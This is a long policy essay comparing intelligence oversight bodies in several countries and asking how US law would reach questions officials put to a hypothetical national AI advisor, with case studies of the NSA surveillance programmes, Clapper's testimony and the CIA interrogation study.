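The Bundestag elects its parliamentary control panel from its own ranks, and each candidate needs the votes of a majority of all Bundestag members. The other parties used this rule in 2022 and 2025 to keep candidates from the far-right AfD off the panel. The rule can deny a large opposition party access to the secrets, whether or not the exclusion is justified.

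The government must report to the panel, unprompted, on the intelligence services' general activities and on events of special importance. It can withhold information to protect sources or the "core area" of executive responsibility, which broadly means ministers' internal deliberations. Members can publish their assessment of a case only if two-thirds of those present agree.

After the Snowden disclosures, a Bundestag inquiry found that the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, had searched its intercepts for the NSA using terms, some of which targeted European governments and companies. The Bundestag's permanent oversight panel had not discovered this in roughly ten years of cooperation between the two agencies. The government refused to give the inquiry the list of terms, partly because the United States had not agreed, and let a retired judge read it instead. The Constitutional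 Court upheld that refusal in 2016.

Four years later, in May 2020, the same court strengthened oversight in a case that journalists and Reporters Without Borders had brought against the BND's surveillance of foreigners abroad. It held that the constitution protects foreigners' communications too, and it required continuous legal review by an independent body. It also required the government to arrange its intelligence partnerships so that reviewers are not blocked by the third-party rule, the understanding that a service shares a partner's secrets with nobody else unless the partner agrees.

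The Bundestag responded by creating the Independent Control Council, which began work in January 2022. Before the BND begins a bulk surveillance measure, the council's six senior judges decide whether it is lawful. A separate group of officials checks how the BND carries it out.

### Canada's three bodies

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP) has up to eleven members from both houses. They hold security clearances and can't use parliamentary immunity as a defence if they reveal secrets. The committee reports to the prime minister, who can order changes to its reports before Parliament sees them.

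In June 2024 Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians reported that some parliamentarians had been "witting or semi-witting" helpers of foreign states. The public version left out the names, so the public could not check the claim and suspicion fell on the whole of Parliament. In January 2025 a judge-led inquiry concluded that the report contained inaccuracies and that there was no evidence of traitors in Parliament. The committee had drawn attention to a serious problem, but its report was a poor basis for judging individuals.

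Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) carries out detailed reviews. Its predecessors each covered one organisation and could not follow a case into another. Since 2019, NSIRA has been able to review any national security activity in any department. In 2020, the Federal Court found that the security service, CSIS, had not told the court that some of the evidence in warrant applications came from activity that was probably illegal. Ministers referred the matter to NSIRA, which in 2022 reported deep problems in how CSIS sought warrants and how the Justice Department advised it.

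The Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, decides whether to approve certain activities that ministers have authorised for CSIS and Canada's signals intelligence agency, as the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *Annual Report on the Access to Information Act 2023–24* explains. He asks whether the minister's conclusions were reasonable. Since taking office in 2022, Simon Noël has pressed both agencies to give ministers fuller information, and his office reports steady improvement. He issued 14 decisions in 2025, the most in any year, according to Narcity's *Intelligence commissioner decisions hit new high*. The number can be this small because each decision covers a broad class of activity.

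### Australia, with France for comparison

Australia separates the oversight roles of politicians and specialists most sharply. Its Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security reviews the intelligence agencies' spending and administration, and has considerable influence over security legislation. The committee can't examine the agencies' intelligence priorities, sources or particular operations.

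Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security can examine matters closed to the parliamentary committee, including operations. The office has existed since 1987 and has powers close to those of a royal commission, the strongest kind of Australian inquiry. It can inspect agencies routinely, without an allegation. In 2020, the Inspector-General checked how the agencies had handled data from the government's COVID-19 contact-tracing app. They had collected some by accident while gathering other material, but there was no evidence that anyone had decrypted or used it. A parliamentary committee would have had trouble establishing this even if it had been allowed to review operations.

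France has a parliamentary delegation with a narrow remit, and an expert commission, the CNCTR, that advises the prime minister on each surveillance request. If the prime minister wants to approve a request against the commission's advice, the country's highest administrative court must rule first. The CNCTR's *Annual Report* (2025) shows that the use of one of the most intrusive techniques, collecting data from computers, more than doubled in five years.

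### The ongoing-operations exclusion

In most of these countries, the law bars the politicians from examining an operation while it is under way. The usual reason is the risk of leaks. A better one is that members who hear about an operation in advance and do not object share responsibility for it and will find it hard to criticise later. The drawback of the bar is that nobody in the legislature can learn of a bad operation in time to stop it.

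The rules differ a good deal in how much they forbid:

- **Australia** excludes particular operations altogether, whether past, current or planned.
- **France** excludes current operations and also the instructions that public authorities have given about them, so the delegation can't see who ordered what.
- **Britain** lets the committee take up a matter if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over and of significant national interest. The committee can also consider a current operation if the prime minister asks it to, or if the agencies volunteer the information.
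- **Canada** lets NSICOP review a current operation unless the responsible minister decides that this would do harm. The minister must give reasons, and the bar lifts when the operation ends.

Germany has no equivalent ban, but its government can decline to answer. The panel covers only the three intelligence services, not the armed forces' cyber units.

### How many committees could receive notice

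In a preprint, Malik and colleagues compared the British, German, French and Australian oversight bodies, the American intelligence committees, and India's parliamentary committee on defence. They scored each on its legal right to classified material, its power to compel evidence, closed sessions, public findings, and whether its remit covers AI or cyber operations. Five had a legal right to classified material and could meet in secret. The researchers' own proposal would require a body that can lawfully receive notice of a particular operation that is under way or about to start. They concluded that at most one of the six, the American committees, could receive such notice, and only for covert action, not for military operations.

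The researchers scored the bodies themselves from the statutes. As a check, they had three separate instances of a language model, without access to the paper, score the same six bodies on the five points and the question about current operations. All three agreed on 30 of the 36 scores. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.82 overall but only 0.24 on the power to compel evidence. The models' scores exactly matched the researchers' only 53 per cent of the time, although 94 per cent were within one step. On current operations, all three models answered yes for the United States, partly for Germany and no for the rest.

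This is weak confirmation because three copies of a language model are likely to make the same mistakes. The researchers accept that it can't replace a second human coder.

The British score also looks too harsh. The 2013 Act lets the committee consider information that the agencies volunteer, so a British government could lawfully tell it about a current operation, though the committee has no right to be told. The finding holds if it is about rights, but the phrase "could lawfully receive" overstates it.

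The comparison also covers only parliamentary bodies. The exclusions do not apply to IPCO, Germany's Independent Control Council or Australia's Inspector-General, all of which deal with planned or ongoing operations. A government that wanted someone outside the executive to know about a current operation could already tell one of these bodies.

### What suits an advisor in continuous use

Parliamentary inquiries are far too slow to oversee a national AI advisor that officials might consult thousands of times a day for years. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee began its inquiry into China in March 2019 and published its report in July 2023. In that time, an advisor's owner would have replaced the system several times. Politicians could still decide the advisor's purpose and budget, and object publicly when a specialist reports abuse.

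The expert bodies' routine inspections suit a national AI advisor better, because an inspector with standing access could read a sample of the query log every month without waiting for a scandal. IPCO's rule for undercover officers could carry over almost directly. An agency's permission to use the advisor would lapse after a year unless inspectors had examined how the agency was using it and a judge had approved the renewal.

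IPCO also shows that an oversight body can approve individual requests on a large scale. It handles more than 300,000 a year, and its whole budget, including inspections and other work, comes to roughly £50 per request. However, most of these are standard requests for phone records, while a question to an advisor can be about anything.

The advisor's reviewer also needs a remit defined by activity, as NSIRA's is. A list of named organisations, like the British committee's, goes out of date as soon as the government moves the advisor to a department not on it. The German court's ruling on the third-party rule matters too, because a company or an allied government may have supplied the system and may object to outsiders seeing how it works.

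Even Canada's exclusion, the mildest of the four, would need redrafting for an AI advisor. It lifts when an operation ends, but a government would consult the advisor continuously. A minister could treat all use of the system as one ongoing operation and refuse review every year for the same reason. The law would have to define each question, or each month of questions, as a completed operation that reviewers could examine.

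## Whether existing oversight law would reach questions put to an advisor

Legislators have mostly written the legal remits of the overseers described so far to cover actions. An American official needs a judge's order to tap a phone in an intelligence case, and a president needs a written finding to arm rebels in secret. An official who asks an AI advisor for a plan has done neither. American law might well require the government to tell some members of Congress that the advisor exists, but it would rarely require anyone to tell them what officials asked it.

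### Capability, operation and advice

Overseers of a national AI advisor could examine a capability, an operation or advice. A capability is something the government is able to do, such as reading encrypted messages. An operation is the use of a capability on someone or something. Advice is what an official hears or reads before deciding. In 1945 the atomic bomb was a capability and the attack on Hiroshima was an operation. The advice came from a committee of officials and scientists, which recommended using the bomb without warning.

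Oversight law reaches capabilities mainly through funding, because they are expensive and Congress must pay for them. It reaches operations through warrants, findings and notice, because operations have targets. It mostly does not cover advice, and this is partly deliberate. Presidents of both parties have argued that advisers who expect publication will hedge, and the courts have partly agreed. Another reason is that bad advice used to harm nobody until other people acted on it, and overseers could try to catch it then.

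The leaker question weakens that practical reason, because the advisor's list would cause most of the harm by itself but would still legally be advice.

### Laws that would reveal the system

Congress is most likely to learn about an advisor as a capability, because an intelligence agency must give notice before it sets up a controlled access programme. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs* has become stricter since December 2024. An agency cannot spend national intelligence money on a new programme until it has given that notice. It must also give notice before it moves a capability out of a programme, except in an urgent counterintelligence case or a reorganisation. Any of the four party leaders can ask for a briefing at any time.

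Since 2022 a similar rule has covered much of the rest of the government. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law* applies to any "element or portion of the Federal Government" outside the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and other bodies that already report on such programmes. It covers special access programmes, which are secret programmes with extra limits on who may know of them, and any "similar sensitive program", including one that the president orders. A programme's managers must notify the four party leaders at least 30 days before starting it, and cannot spend anything until they have briefed them. Every February they must report the programme's cost and briefly describe it. For a new programme, they must also identify existing ones with similar technology or a similar mission.

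This is probably the closest thing in current law to a duty to disclose a national AI advisor outside the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon. However, it covers only specially protected programmes, and an agency that runs a commercial model on its ordinary classified network may not have created one. The rule also doesn't mention the White House. "Any element or portion" seems broad enough to include it, but a president's lawyers could reply that Congress has no power to regulate the president's own office. The Justice Department made much the same argument in April 2026 against the law on presidential records. Even with full compliance, four people would learn what the system costs and roughly what it is for, but the law would not entitle them to hear about any of the questions put to it.

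### Three questions and five triggers

The table applies five kinds of American law to the three test questions, assuming the system exists and the leaders know about it. It shows who outside the executive would have to be told, and when.

| Legal trigger | Destabilising a foreign currency | Defeating a bill's opponents | Finding likely leakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence activity | Intelligence committees, if an intelligence agency asks and thinks the matter significant; no fixed date | Nobody | Intelligence committees, on the same terms |
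| Covert action | Committees or Gang of Eight, only if the president approves a plan; normally before it starts | Nobody | Nobody |
| Electronic surveillance | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody at first; the FISA court if officials then want a wiretap |
| Appropriations | Nobody | Nobody, unless an agency admits to illegal spending | Nobody |
| Records law | Possibly a committee or the public, usually years later | The same | The same |

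Much depends on the phrase "intelligence activities", which has no full definition. The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* specifies only that the phrase includes covert action and financial intelligence. The 1976 resolution that created the Senate committee extends the committee's jurisdiction to the analysis and use of information about foreign countries that bears on national security, which describes the currency question well. But a Senate resolution does not bind the president. An executive order that Ronald Reagan signed in 1981 defines intelligence activities as whatever the intelligence agencies are authorized to do under that order. Under that definition, a CIA analyst who asked the currency question would be engaged in an intelligence activity, but a White House aide who asked it probably would not. The Justice Department took a similarly narrow view in 2019,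 when it kept the complaint about Trump's call to Ukraine from the committees.

The intelligence committees would seldom learn of even an analyst's question to the advisor. Read literally, the duty to keep them informed covers all intelligence activities, but no agency could report every question its analysts ask, and the committees could not read that many reports. The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* requires a written report, with an explanation of why the matter is important, only for significant activities an agency expects to undertake and for significant failures, and the agency decides what is significant.

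The committees can also request material. For ordinary intelligence activities, they can ask an agency for what it holds itself, but for a covert action they can ask for relevant material held by any department, agency or entity of the government. If the president signed a finding to attack the currency, the committees could therefore request the planning record, including the relevant part of the query log, from whoever had it. This may be the strongest tool in existing law for reaching advice, but the committees can use it only for an operation they already know about. Planning a covert action is not itself covert action, so if the president read the advisor's plan and dropped it, he would not have to tell anyone.

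The question about the bill falls outside the intelligence laws because it concerns domestic politics. Congress limits such activity mainly through spending law. For decades it has forbidden agencies to spend money on publicity or propaganda that it has not authorised, and a criminal statute restricts the use of public money to lobby Congress. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken such bans by promoting a clean-water rule on social media. That campaign was public, but a plan for dividing the bill's opponents would sit in a file and look like ordinary staff work, since White House staff routinely help the president pass or defeat bills. An agency must report illegal spending to Congress immediately, but it must first conclude that it has broken the law.

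The surveillance law hardly applies to the leaker question, because it governs the acquisition of communications and the agency already has the records. The exception would be if those records included raw Section 702 data. The law defines a query of that data as the use of search terms to retrieve communications of or about Americans. It is unsettled whether an official makes a query by asking an advisor to pick out resentful employees without typing a name, phone number or email address. If so, the query would need a supervisor's approval and an audit, both of which take place inside the executive.

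The Privacy Act of 1974 comes closer, because it makes agencies notify committees in both houses before they start certain programmes that match one set of computerised personnel records against another. But Congress exempted matching for foreign counterintelligence and for security clearance checks, and an agency hunting leakers could probably claim one of those exemptions.

### Records law and the president's own questions

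Records laws apply to all three questions because they cover official documents whatever their subject, but they work slowly. An agency's exchanges with an advisor would normally be federal records. Members of the public could request them under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency could withhold anything classified and could withhold its internal deliberations for 25 years.

White House records fall under a separate law, the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which Congress passed after Richard Nixon made an agreement that would have let the government eventually destroy his Oval Office tapes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026), a president must adequately document his official deliberations and decisions, but while he is in office he controls the records and the Act gives Congress no right to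 see them. The public can get access no sooner than five years after he leaves office, and he can close some categories for up to 12 years. A committee can subpoena a former president's records sooner if it cannot get the information elsewhere, but both the former and the sitting president can still claim privilege.

A transcript of a president's exchange with an advisor would almost certainly be a presidential record. It is less clear whether he has to create one. His lawyers could argue that a memo recording the decision documents it adequately, and that nobody has to log the exchange.

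The Act's future is in doubt. On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding, declared the whole Act unconstitutional and advised that the president "need not further comply". It argued that Congress's power over agencies does not extend to the president's office, and that presidents had owned their papers for most of American history. Just Security's *The Presidential Records Act is Constitutional* replies that earlier presidents complied without serious objection and that scholars had hardly questioned the law. The Congressional Research Service adds that the Office of Legal Counsel ignored what may be Congress's best argument, its constitutional power to make rules for federal property. The Supreme Court upheld a similar law on Nixon's papers in 1977, a decision the Justice Department now calls wrong.

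The critics are winning this argument so far. On 20 May Judge John Bates, who ruled against the NSA in 2011, found the Act "likely constitutional" and ordered most White House employees to obey it. CBS News' *Judge orders White House staff to comply with presidential records law* reports that the order covers the National Security Council but not the president or the vice-president. Law&Crime's *Judge blocks trump admin from completely disregarding Presidential Records Act* reports that Bates thought the records most at risk were those on personal devices, those that the president or vice-president creates himself, and those that the president discards. A question that the president typed to an advisor would fall in that group, but the order does not bind him.

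The government appealed, and three judges heard the case on 16 October. The administration argues that keeping all these records is a burden and could discourage advisers from speaking honestly to the president, according to KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026). *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the judges pressed the administration's lawyer to say where the president's authority over his work documents would end. If the administration wins, the main general duty to preserve a president's questions will be gone.

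### The President's Daily Brief

Presidents already have expert advisors who answer in writing. Since the 1960s the intelligence agencies have prepared the President's Daily Brief, a short collection of their most important assessments. The president decides who else may read it, usually the vice-president, the national security adviser and a few cabinet members. The intelligence committees receive many other reports from these agencies, but not normally the brief.

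The best-known item in the President's Daily Brief was written partly to answer a question from the president. According to the 9/11 Commission's final report, George W. Bush asked his briefers several times in the spring and summer of 2001 whether any of the terrorist threats they were reporting pointed to the United States. CIA analysts wrote an article in response, which Bush received on 6 August under the title "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US".

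Outsiders took 32 months to obtain that article. The press reported in May 2002 that Bush had received a warning. The two intelligence committees, which were holding a joint inquiry, asked for the brief, and the administration refused. The administration also resisted the commission at first, although the commission could issue subpoenas. In October 2003 its chairman, Thomas Kean, said publicly that he might issue one. The following month the White House agreed to let a team of four read selected briefs and take notes, which the White House would review before the other commissioners saw them. Two of the ten commissioners protested. On 8 April 2004, Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, gave the article's title in televised testimony, and two days later the White House declassified the text.

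An outside body, the 9/11 Commission, eventually read the president's advice, which is evidence that this kind of secrecy can be overcome. But that happened only after nearly 3,000 deaths, in an election year, and it took a commission with its own statute and a public threat of legal action. The commissioners also knew which document they wanted, because someone had told reporters about it. The CIA published the briefs of Presidents Kennedy to Ford only in 2015 and 2016, with passages removed.

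The commission learned as much from interviews as from the article itself. Bush told it that the article was historical in nature, but two of the CIA analysts involved said they had wanted to convey that the threat was current and serious. An article written by an AI advisor would have no human authors to interview. But if the government had preserved a copy of the system, investigators might be able to put the same question to it again, which was impossible in 2004.

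### Executive privilege

A president who withholds advice from Congress or a court usually relies on executive privilege, a right to keep certain communications confidential. The Constitution does not mention this right, which the Supreme Court first recognised in United States v. Nixon (1974). The case concerned recordings of Nixon's conversations, the closest thing to a query log that any president has kept. A hidden system had made the recordings since 1971, and investigators learned of it only in July 1973, when former aide Alexander Butterfield answered a question from the staff of the Senate's Watergate committee.

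A special prosecutor subpoenaed recordings of 64 of President Nixon's conversations for the criminal trial of his associates. All eight justices who took part agreed that a president's talks with his advisers are presumptively privileged, but that the privilege must give way to a demonstrated, specific need for evidence in a criminal trial. Nixon surrendered the tapes and resigned about two weeks after the ruling.

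Congress cannot rely on *United States v. Nixon* as a prosecutor could. The justices said that they were not ruling on demands from Congress, and that Nixon had not claimed to be protecting military or diplomatic secrets, to which courts defer most. The Senate's Watergate committee had sued for five of Nixon's White House tapes. A federal appeals court ruled against the committee in May 1974 because it had not shown that the tapes were critical to its work, particularly since a House committee already had copies.

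Trump v. Mazars (2020) added a further hurdle for Congress, although the case did not involve executive privilege. House committees had subpoenaed Donald Trump's private financial records from his accountants and banks. The Supreme Court ruled, by seven votes to two, that Congress did not have to meet the demanding test applied to Nixon's tapes, but that these subpoenas needed closer scrutiny than ordinary ones. Judges must now consider whether Congress could reasonably get the information elsewhere, whether the subpoena is broader than necessary, how strong the evidence is for Congress's legislative purpose, and how much the subpoena would burden the president. The House settled with Trump over the accountants' records in September 2022, more than three years after the first subpoenas and well after he had left office.

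Neither case settles how far confidentiality would protect a president's exchanges with an AI advisor. The Nixon ruling gave two main reasons for confidentiality: advisers who expect publicity may soften what they say, and a president needs to be "free to explore alternatives" in private. The first reason is weak for an AI's answers, because an AI has no career to protect. The second is as strong as ever for the president's questions, and perhaps stronger, because he may tell a machine things he would not say to his staff. A court could plausibly order the release of the answers and protect the questions, but most answers would reveal what he had asked.

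Mazars suggests that committees could subpoena a company that ran the advisor for the government, as they subpoenaed the accountants in that case. This would work only if the company had kept the records, and under a zero-retention contract it would have nothing to hand over.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress has once managed to oversee a secret capability directly and continuously. In 1946 it gave control of atomic energy to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to watch it. The joint committee had nine members from each house, with no more than five of each nine from one party. Many scholars consider it the most powerful committee in the history of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, and its powers were certainly unusual:

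- All bills on atomic energy went to it. When the two houses passed different versions, its own members negotiated the compromise.
- The Atomic Energy Commission had a statutory duty to keep it "fully and currently informed". In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Pentagon's atomic work and required every other agency to answer the committee's requests in the field.
- It had about 20 staff, when the law allowed most committees ten, and it could borrow the commission's experts.
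- From 1951, the commission had to lay certain decisions before it for 30 days, beginning with the exchange of secret atomic data with other countries. The delay gave the committee a chance to block them.

The committee rarely needed to block anything, because it insisted on information while decisions were still pending and so helped make them. One scholar credits it with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb and with saving the first nuclear submarine from Navy opposition. It knew far more than the rest of Congress. Stuart Symington had served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for about eighteen years without learning how many nuclear weapons the United States had or where they were. He found out after he joined the joint committee in 1971.

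Lewis Strauss withheld some information even from this committee. He became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1953 and was also President Eisenhower's personal adviser on atomic energy, and he argued that sharing the information would damage his ability to give the president confidential counsel. Senator Clinton Anderson, who became the committee's chairman in 1955, fought him bitterly. Strauss declined another term in 1958, and the next year the Senate rejected his nomination as commerce secretary after Anderson led the opposition. The committee's senators agreed to confirm his successor at the commission, John McCone, only after he assured them that he shared their view of how the agency should work.

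The committee prevailed over a confidential adviser by making his silence damaging to him. Congress could not put that kind of pressure on a machine, but it could put it on the official in charge of the machine if that person needed Senate confirmation.

The main criticism of the joint committee is that it came to promote the programme it oversaw. Its members believed in nuclear power and weapons, and from 1957 they used legislation to start projects that the executive had opposed. Symington was shocked by the influence over the committee of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. In 1976 Common Cause, a public advocacy group, called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". The rest of Congress was poorly placed to object because few members knew the subject and the committee guarded its information. According to a 1974 White House paper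 in the Ford Library, many members felt inadequately informed about nuclear matters, even though the committee published numerous unclassified reports.

The charge seems fair. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal concluded in a largely admiring 1961 study that the country would almost certainly have invested substantially less in atomic energy with ordinary committees. The committee mostly checked presidents by pushing them to do more. A similar committee for an AI advisor might learn everything about the advisor and still push to expand it.

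Public worry about reactor safety grew in the early 1970s, and some members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy began to doubt its mission. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and divided its work between two new agencies. Other committees took over parts of the joint committee's jurisdiction, and both houses abolished it in August 1977. A subchapter of the U.S. Code still bears the committee's name. One section there, *Information and assistance to Congressional committees*, requires the energy secretary and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to keep the responsible committees informed.

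In 2004 the 9/11 Commission suggested the joint committee as a model for overseeing intelligence, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* has since suggested a joint committee on AI. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in 2004 that the intelligence committees already had the same right to be "fully and currently informed" but far less power. So the joint committee's strength must have come largely from other sources, including the unity of its members, its monopoly on information within Congress, and presidents who seldom resisted it. Congress could not restore the 30-day veto in its old form, because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions without passing a law. A new committee would have to use its control over the advisor's budget instead.

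## What overseers know and who tells them

By law, the intelligence committees should be as well informed as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was. In practice they learn mostly what the agencies choose to tell them. This condition is called information asymmetry: the overseen know much more than the overseer and control what the overseer learns. An overseer can be ignorant in four ways:

- She may not know that an activity exists.
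- She may know that it exists but not know the details, such as its scale or legal basis.
- She may know the details but not understand the technology.
- She may understand all of this and still be unable to judge whether the results are any good.

Three American programmes are well enough documented to compare what officials told overseers with what the records later showed.

### The warrantless surveillance programme

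A few members of Congress knew about the NSA's warrantless eavesdropping almost from the start. White House officials and Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, briefed the chair and senior opposition member of each intelligence committee on 25 October 2001, according to the *Unclassified Report On The President's Surveillance Program* (2009), a joint report by the inspectors general of five agencies. The NSA counted about 49 briefings for members and staff by January 2007, but only 17 took place before The New York Times exposed the programme in December 2005.

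The lawmakers who were briefed later recalled being told rather little. According to CBS News' *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan*, Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate committee in 2001, remembered a "fairly mechanical" briefing on changes in international surveillance, with no mention of spying on people inside the United States. Jane Harman, who became the senior Democrat on the House committee in 2003, wrote that officials assured her that the programme was legal and that the Justice Department's top officials fully reviewed it every 45 to 60 days.

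Jay Rockefeller, her counterpart in the Senate, sent Vice-President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter after a briefing on 17 July 2003. A critical blog post, emptywheel's *Jane Harman v. Jello Jay* (2008), reproduces the letter. Rockefeller wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and that secrecy rules barred him from consulting his staff, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". The briefing reminded him of a Pentagon data-mining project that the Senate was then voting to stop funding. He sealed a copy of the letter in the committee's secure rooms. The reporter James Risen found no evidence that Cheney replied, according to a timeline kept by EFF, a digital rights group.

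The inspectors general later found that the legal assurances were unreliable. John Ashcroft, the attorney general, signed the first authorisation on the day he learned of the programme. The White House let so few Justice Department lawyers know about it that the department could not properly review its legality at first. When more lawyers saw the original legal analysis, they thought it had serious factual and legal flaws, and in March 2004 several senior officials nearly resigned over it.

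Defenders of the programme reply that the overseers were content with it. Hayden told the inspectors general that nobody at the briefings had suggested stopping. Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the Senate committee, told reporters he had heard no objection from Rockefeller in nearly three years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Defends Domestic Spying*. The two sides also disagree about an emergency meeting in March 2004, when the White House asked congressional leaders for help against the Justice Department's revolt. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, testified that the leaders had recommended continuing the programme. Rockefeller called this untruthful. Nancy Pelosi accepted that most of those present had supported the programme but said she had not.

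Roberts has a point that a letter in a safe is a weak objection, but Rockefeller explained in it why he could not object more strongly. He knew the programme existed but lacked the details, technical help and legal advice he needed to challenge it.

FBI agents and CIA analysts told the inspectors general that they had trouble isolating the programme's contribution because it was one source among many, according to PBS's *US releases 6-year-old NSA surveillance report*. The inspectors general interviewed more than 200 people, but Ashcroft and the former CIA director George Tenet were among those who refused, as Democracy Now!'s *Gov’t Report* recounts. The NSA's own inspector general asked the White House for records of its meetings about the programme and had received no response when it published its findings.

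### The telephone records and Clapper's answer

The NSA's bulk collection of American phone records began under the same presidential authorisations, and the FISA court started supervising it in 2006. The judges relied on inaccurate descriptions of the collection for nearly three years, but the intelligence committees at least knew it existed.

In this case the executive offered to tell the rest of Congress. In December 2009 the Justice Department (2009) sent the House intelligence committee a classified description of the programme and agreed that all members should have access to the information before they voted on renewing the law behind the programme. Weich (2011), the department's head of legislative affairs, sent the committees an updated version in February 2011. The Senate committee told other senators that they could read it. The House committee chose not to pass it on, and later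 confirmed this to Representative Justin Amash's office, according to International Business Times' *NSA FISA Metadata Program*. Emptywheel's *Administration's Own White Paper Backs Claim Mike Rogers Did Not Share Dragnet* (2013) counts at least 65 members who voted on the renewal that year without any way to know what they were renewing.

On 12 March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, in a public hearing whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir", and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden says he sent Clapper the question a day earlier and offered him a chance to correct the answer afterwards (WKNO, 2013). Edward Snowden's documents showed in June that the answer was false. Mediaite's *James Clapper Apologizes For NSA Testimony, Upgrades ‘Least Truthful’ Answer To ‘Erroneous’* reports that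 Clapper first called it the "least untruthful" reply he could give, and then said he had misunderstood the question as being about Section 702. In a letter of 21 June he called the answer "clearly erroneous" and apologised.

When Clapper gave his misleading answer, the whole committee already knew the true one. FAS's *The Clapper “Lie,” and the Senate Intelligence Committee* argues that he misled the public and that the committee became complicit by leaving the record uncorrected for three months. That seems right, because the committee could have announced that the hearing record contained errors without revealing any secret. An overseer who knows the truth but feels unable to say so is not much better for citizens than one who doesn't know it.

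Officials also claimed that the NSA's surveillance had helped stop 54 terrorist plots. When senators questioned the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, that October, he conceded that the phone records had been decisive in only one or two cases. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small executive agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, then examined the classified files. It reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome. A majority of the board also concluded that the programme went beyond what its statute allowed, as Hunton's *PCLOB Report Concludes NSA's Bulk Collection of Customer Phone Records Unlawful* explains. The committees had received briefings on the programme for years but had published no such assessment.

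### The CIA's interrogations

The CIA began using what it called enhanced interrogation techniques, including waterboarding, in August 2002. It told the leaders of the intelligence committees about them that September, but did not tell the other members until September 2006, on the day President Bush acknowledged the programme publicly.

The Senate committee then did something unusual and went to the raw files. Over about four years its staff went through more than six million pages of cables, emails and memos, and wrote a report of some 6,700 pages, of which the committee published a summary in December 2014. An appendix compares what Hayden, by then the CIA's director, told the committee in a closed hearing in April 2007 with what the agency's own records contained:

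| Subject | What the committee heard | What the staff found in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Number of detainees | Fewer than 100 | At least 119, of whom at least 26 did not meet the CIA's own standard for detention |
| Interrogators | Carefully chosen and screened | Some had documented histories of violence or of problems controlling anger |
| Punches and kicks | Never used | Used on some detainees |
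| Value | Intelligence that the CIA could not have obtained otherwise | None of the 20 most prominent examples stood up |

The CIA disputed much of this. In its official response, it admitted some errors but denied any systematic effort to mislead. It maintained that the interrogations had produced valuable intelligence, and said nobody could know whether other methods would have produced the same information. Republican members objected that the staff had interviewed none of the officers involved. A criminal investigation had made interviews difficult, and the Republicans had withdrawn from the study because of that investigation. The figures in the first row are hard to dispute because they come from the agency's own paperwork. The value of the interrogations is much more open to dispute, because it depends on what detainees would have said under different treatment.

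The CIA controlled the evidence throughout. In 2005 it destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations, although Harman had advised against this in writing two years earlier. The press report that revealed the destruction led to the Senate study. The committee's staff had to work in a building leased by the CIA, on computers the CIA had set up, and could read each document only after contractors had read it. This arrangement accounted for most of the study's cost of about $40 million. In 2010 CIA staff twice removed documents or pages that the committee could already see, about 920 in all.

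In January 2014 the agency went further and searched the committee's side of the network to find out how the staff had obtained an internal CIA review that supported some of their conclusions. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, accused the CIA of this in a Senate speech in March, and its director, John Brennan, denied it. In July the agency's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files. Brennan apologised to Feinstein. A review board made up mostly of people from the CIA recommended no punishments.

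### Why committees seldom go looking

The Senate's study of interrogation was exceptional. In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, explains why such oversight is rare and mostly blames Congress. Intelligence work wins members few votes because they can't describe it to constituents, it brings little money to most districts, and few interest groups follow it. Congress has also weakened its own overseers. House rules limited most members to eight years on the intelligence committee, so they had to leave about when they had learned the subject, and the Senate had a similar limit until 2004. The appropriations committees controlled the money. Zegart argues that members kept these arrangements because fixing them would have taken power from other committees.

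Zegart's argument fits the phone records case well, since the House committee had the information and didn't share it. It explains the Senate study less well, because that work hurt several members politically and offered no obvious electoral reward. She wrote before either story came out, and her account is best read as a description of what usually happens.

More briefings would not necessarily help. Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence in the Intelligence Community* reports that the committees and the agencies already exchange hundreds of reports, calls and meetings a year, but that these often focus so much on detail that the committees still feel uninformed. The article recommends that the committees trust the agencies more and judge them as a company's board judges its managers. The three cases suggest that this trust would be misplaced unless somebody could check the files. A better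 proposal in the article is to have staff cover a subject such as AI across all the agencies, so that they could become experts in it. Most committee staff now cover one agency each and can't be expected to understand everything it does.

Legislators may have stronger electoral incentives to oversee AI, since voters worry about it. The news agency AP described a House roundtable in April 2026 where members raised many fears, including about chatbots in government offices and AI in the war with Iran. But Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to write sensible safeguards.

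### Inspectors general, the privacy board and the GAO

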